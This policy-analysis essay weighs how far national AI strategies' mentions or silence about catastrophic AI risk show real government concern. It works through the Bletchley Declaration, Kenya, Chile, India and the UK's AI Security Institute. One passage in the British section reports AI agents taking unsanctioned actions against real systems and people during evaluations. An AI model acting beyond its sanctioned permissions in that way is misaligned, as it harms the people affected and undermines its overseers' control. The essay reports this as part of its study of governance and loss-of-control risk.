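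A mention is fairly safe evidence of awareness, because somebody had to write the sentence, though it may have been a single adviser in one ministry. Silence is much weaker evidence of ignorance. Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries* sorted governments' goals by whether the plans state them deliberately and whether other evidence about the country supports them. Research and access to data met both criteria. Democratic governments announced better public services as a goal, but the other evidence didn't support this. Ethics and governance had supporting evidence, but the plans did not deliberately express the goal. The article doesn't explain what counted as evidence, and none of its goals concerns catastrophic risk. Still, its findings suggest that a plan can understate what a government does as well as exaggerate it.

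Spending is a better guide to a government's priorities than word counts. Canada promised its AI safety institute $50 million in 2026, equivalent to at most 2.5 percent of the more than C$2 billion in its strategy. A word count would not show that proportion. The amount isn't necessarily too small, since testing models costs far less than building data centres.

Governments often fail to act on the priorities they state. Iluobe and Selvan rated the strategies of six African countries medium-high or high for safety, but *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found no dedicated AI safety institute or office on the continent. Only 26.8 percent of the states it covers showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability.

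The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) rates 24 countries on publicly verifiable arrangements, such as institutions, standards and incident reporting, rather than on the wording of their policies. Most did fairly well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30 percent (at most seven countries) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The ratings cover all kinds of frontier AI risk, from fraud to extinction, so they don't isolate catastrophic risk either.

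A mention of catastrophic risk usually carries more information about a government's concern than silence does. In a made-up example, 20 of 100 governments are seriously worried about the risk. Six of those 20 mention it in their AI strategies, and so do four of the other 80, perhaps in a definition. Of the ten that mention it, 60 percent are worried, compared with about 16 percent (14 of 90) of those that don't. A mention therefore raises the probability that a government is worried from 20 to 60 percent, while silence lowers it only to 16.

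Silence would be stronger evidence of a lack of concern in a document where worried governments nearly always mention catastrophic AI risk, such as an official assessment of frontier AI. If 18 of the 20 worried governments mentioned it there, only two of the 80 or so silent governments would be worried.

### Reasons for silence

A strategy may omit catastrophic risk for several reasons, and more than one can apply at once. The table lists evidence that would help to separate them:

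| Possible reason | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The strategy predates ChatGPT | The next edition adds the risk | The next edition is silent too |
| The strategy is an economic plan | The same government covers the risk in another document | Its other documents are silent too |
| The country builds no frontier models | Officials give this as the reason | Similar countries mention the risk |
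| Defence or emergency planners handle it | A risk register, exercise or defence paper covers it | Officials with access to those plans confirm that they don't |
| Officials doubt the risk | They considered a passage and rejected it | Nobody ever proposed one |
| The text follows an international template | Its wording and its gaps match the template | The government added other subjects of its own |
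| Officials know little about the risk | They can't describe it in interviews | They have discussed it in detail elsewhere |

The lack of a frontier developer is a plausible reason for many countries' silence about catastrophic risk. LaForge (2024) reports in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance on the Global South* that 101 of the 109 most important machine learning models came from the United States, Western Europe or China. But it can't be the whole explanation. Schwab and colleagues count the United Kingdom among the countries without a frontier developer (Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner), and the British government has written about the risk since 2021.

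The UK's public National Risk Register, an emergency-planning document, listed AI as a long-term "chronic" risk in 2023, but a corpus of AI strategies would not include it. Neither Schwab and colleagues nor the World Internet Conference covered defence, so their results can't show whether a government that doesn't mention catastrophic risk in the documents they studied has dealt with it in defence.

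*The Global South can't afford to sit out the AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, gives limited knowledge as the explanation, describing understanding of AI as shallow even among policymakers in many developing countries. Iluobe and Selvan add the practical reason that disinformation and privacy violations have identifiable victims and fit existing regulations, whereas the longer-term risks are diffuse and hard to turn into a policy measure. An official might therefore worry about advanced AI but not know what to propose in a five-year plan.

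Of the possible reasons for a strategy's silence on catastrophic risk, doubt about the risk is the hardest to establish, because officials rarely publish why they leave something out. Interviews, early drafts and replies to public consultations would help.

### Signatories of the Bletchley Declaration

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The text doesn't use the terms "AGI", "existential risk", "extinction" or "loss of control", but it refers to unintended "issues of control".

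The countries represented include Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda in Africa, Brazil and Chile in Latin America, and India, Indonesia and the Philippines, among others, in Asia. Kenya, Chile and India each show a different problem with comparing the declaration to a national strategy.

The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) is recent enough to define large language models and retrieval-augmented generation among the twelve terms in its introduction, but it does not define AGI or frontier AI. The only dangers the introduction describes in any detail are automated cyberattacks, disinformation and unauthorised surveillance. If the strategy discusses more severe dangers, it most likely does so in a later section on Kenya's main concerns about AI, which starts on page 20.

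The strategy's economic purpose is a good explanation for the silence in those first 16 pages, since the government wants to make Kenya Africa's leading hub for AI models. Foreign influence is a weaker one, because the Kenyan government thanks the British foreign ministry for its support, and Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit. The EU and Germany's development ministry paid for the strategy, according to Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *Kenya launches national AI strategy*.

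Other evidence points to more interest in advanced AI than the opening pages suggest. Kenya is the only African member of the network of safety institutes, and Schwab and colleagues describe the duties that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting for AI providers as among the most demanding in their sample. These duties may not concern catastrophic risk, but they make it unlikely that Kenya cares only about adoption.

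Chile's AI policy can help test whether a strategy's age explains its silence. Chile published its first AI policy in 2021 and updated it after ChatGPT's release. In the new version, *Aprueba actualización de la "Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial"* (2025), the Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación writes that rapid progress in AI prompted the update, which concentrates on governance and ethics. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed Public Consultation on National Artificial Intelligence Policy 2024*, the changes cover climate change, children and the workforce.

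The first five of the policy's 18 pages don't mention AGI, existential risk, catastrophic harm or weapons. They twice describe AI as a "tecnología de propósito general" (general-purpose technology), which is the economists' term for a technology with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity. Counting it as a reference to general-purpose AI would be a mistake. If the governance chapter that follows doesn't mention these topics either, the policy's age can't explain the omission.

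An international template may explain why Chile's updated AI policy doesn't mention catastrophic risk. The ministry adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system and used UNESCO's method for assessing a country's readiness. The Government of Chile (2024) wrote in its explanation of an AI bill that the results of this assessment led to the update. More than 300 people took part in the assessment between June and September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. But the ministry also ran an online consultation with 640 participants from January to March 2024 and published a closing report. A researcher could check that report for concerns about catastrophic risk and for the ministry's response. If somebody raised the subject and the ministry declined to add it, UNESCO's template would no longer be a sufficient explanation.

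India's 2018 strategy predates the Bletchley Declaration by five years, so comparing the two cannot show how the government reacted to the declaration. India's 2025 guidelines would be the right text to compare, and they contain a provision on loss of control.

The declaration is also weak evidence that a government prioritizes catastrophic AI risk. It provides no money, sets no deadline for national measures, and doesn't require anyone to amend a strategy. It lets countries classify risks according to "national circumstances". It also gives the developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, so a government could agree with the whole text and still consider the risk a matter for American companies.

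The 29 endorsements are not independent opinions either, because the governments all approved a single negotiated text and refusing to join would have attracted attention. New Zealand's decision to join in October 2024 is arguably better evidence of concern, since almost a year had passed and nobody was waiting for its answer. Even so, the officials who deal with summits may not be the ones who write the national strategy.

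### When a mention means little

A mention may be only a definition, as in India's 2018 strategy, or a sentence borrowed from elsewhere, so it is also a mistake to treat every mention as a sign of concern. Chile's policy includes the principle that people must be able to control and monitor AI systems adequately. A coder interpreting it broadly could record this as a provision on loss of control. But the Spanish wording is almost identical to a recital in the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved a month before Chile's minister signed the decree. The neighbouring principles on privacy, transparency and discrimination also resemble the European ones.

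A small ministry may copy a principle because it agrees with it and has no time to draft its own, so borrowing doesn't prove indifference. But we can't tell from the borrowed sentence whether anyone in the Chilean government considered an AI system that resists shutdown. Software that detects shared passages could find borrowed text before coders interpret it.

A promise without a budget has a similar weakness. The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration resolved to support an international research network on frontier AI safety but didn't specify who would pay for it. Coders could record whether each mention includes a responsible body, a sum and a deadline. Canada's promise to expand its safety institute includes at least a body and a sum.

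### The British record

The United Kingdom is the best case for comparing words with institutions, because it has a record of both since 2021:

| Date | What the government wrote or announced | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | A sentence on non-aligned AGI in the national strategy | No body devoted to testing advanced models |
| April 2023 | An initial £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models | The taskforce |
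| November 2023 | The Bletchley Declaration | The AI Safety Institute, successor to the taskforce |
| January 2025 | An action plan on AI and economic growth | The same institute |
| February 2025 | A new name, the AI Security Institute | The same institute |

Tracking only the term "AGI" in the main British plans would suggest that the government's concern faded between the 2021 strategy and the later documents that Koundouri and colleagues examined. But over the same period, the government created its first body for testing advanced models, which became one of the best known in the world.

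The government said the institute's new name reflected a focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, though dropping "safety" could similarly be misread as a loss of interest in severe risks. The institute also continued to work on loss of control. In July 2026 it published an account of AI agents that had taken unsanctioned actions against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs.

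A government can set up an institution to evaluate AI models without gaining control over the risk. Almost none of the evaluation bodies in Schwab and colleagues' sample have the power to act on what they find, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. The British institute, for example, can discover that a model is dangerous but has no legal power to stop its release.

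We also can't credit the 2021 sentence with creating the institute, because ChatGPT came out and the prime minister changed twice between the two. Segun and colleagues list safety institutes in the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada as further results of the Bletchley summit. The American, Japanese and Canadian governments seem to have founded theirs without writing about AGI in official documents, though the evidence for this is Koundouri and colleagues' rather weak search.

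### Is silence a gap?

Researchers who see silence as neglect argue that poorer countries may suffer most from advanced AI. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) describes six dangers for countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, including economic decline, worse armed conflict and lasting authoritarian rule. The sixth is that AI might not act in line with human values, which could cause great loss of life and possibly human extinction. The paper, whose first author coordinates a Kenyan research programme on AI safety, concedes that poverty, conflict and weak institutions already take up much of these governments' attention, but concludes that general concern about AI isn't enough.

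Iluobe and Selvan reject the idea that safety is a luxury for countries that have met their basic needs. They point out that disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already happening, and that choices made now about infrastructure and standards will be hard to reverse. The second point is stronger, because African strategies do discuss disinformation and job losses, and the urgency of these problems doesn't show that governments should also write about AI that escapes human control.

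Other researchers defend a focus on present harms and development. *AI and the Global South* (2026), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, recommends that these countries adopt flexible policies suited to their needs. Brookings' *AI in the Global South* notes that ethical concerns about AI add to existing development priorities. Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian businessman whom Iluobe and Selvan quote, goes further, saying that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while people lack electricity.

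Segun and colleagues, a group of African researchers and practitioners, take a position between the two. They fear that international bodies will focus on the technical side of AI safety and so overlook social and economic harm, to which Africa is more exposed. The first of their five proposals is to protect the rights of those most vulnerable to such harm. But they include existential risk in their definition of AI safety and want an African AI safety institute. Their paper is a good argument for putting present harms first, but not for leaving out severe risks.

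Much of the dispute depends on whether a country without frontier developers can do anything about the risk. Schwab and colleagues summarise the policy analyst Anton Leicht's view that such countries can't realistically constrain American developers and should govern how people use AI instead. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) examines the role of these countries in governance focused on global catastrophic risk. If Leicht is right, a paragraph on AGI in the Kenyan or Chilean strategy would change very little, and leaving it out is a reasonable editorial decision.

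His argument is more convincing for loss of control than for CBRN uplift. A government that has no influence over how a company in California trains its models can still regulate its own laboratories, restrict sales of dangerous pathogens and prepare its hospitals for an outbreak. A country without frontier developers therefore still has reason to address AI-assisted weapons, but it may reasonably do so in a biosecurity plan, which a study of AI strategies wouldn't cover.

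Scarce resources also justify some omissions better than others. Founding a safety institute takes scientists and money that a health or energy ministry may need more urgently. Adding a paragraph on catastrophic risk to an 80-page strategy takes very little of either, so the paragraph would also be poor evidence that the government intends to act.
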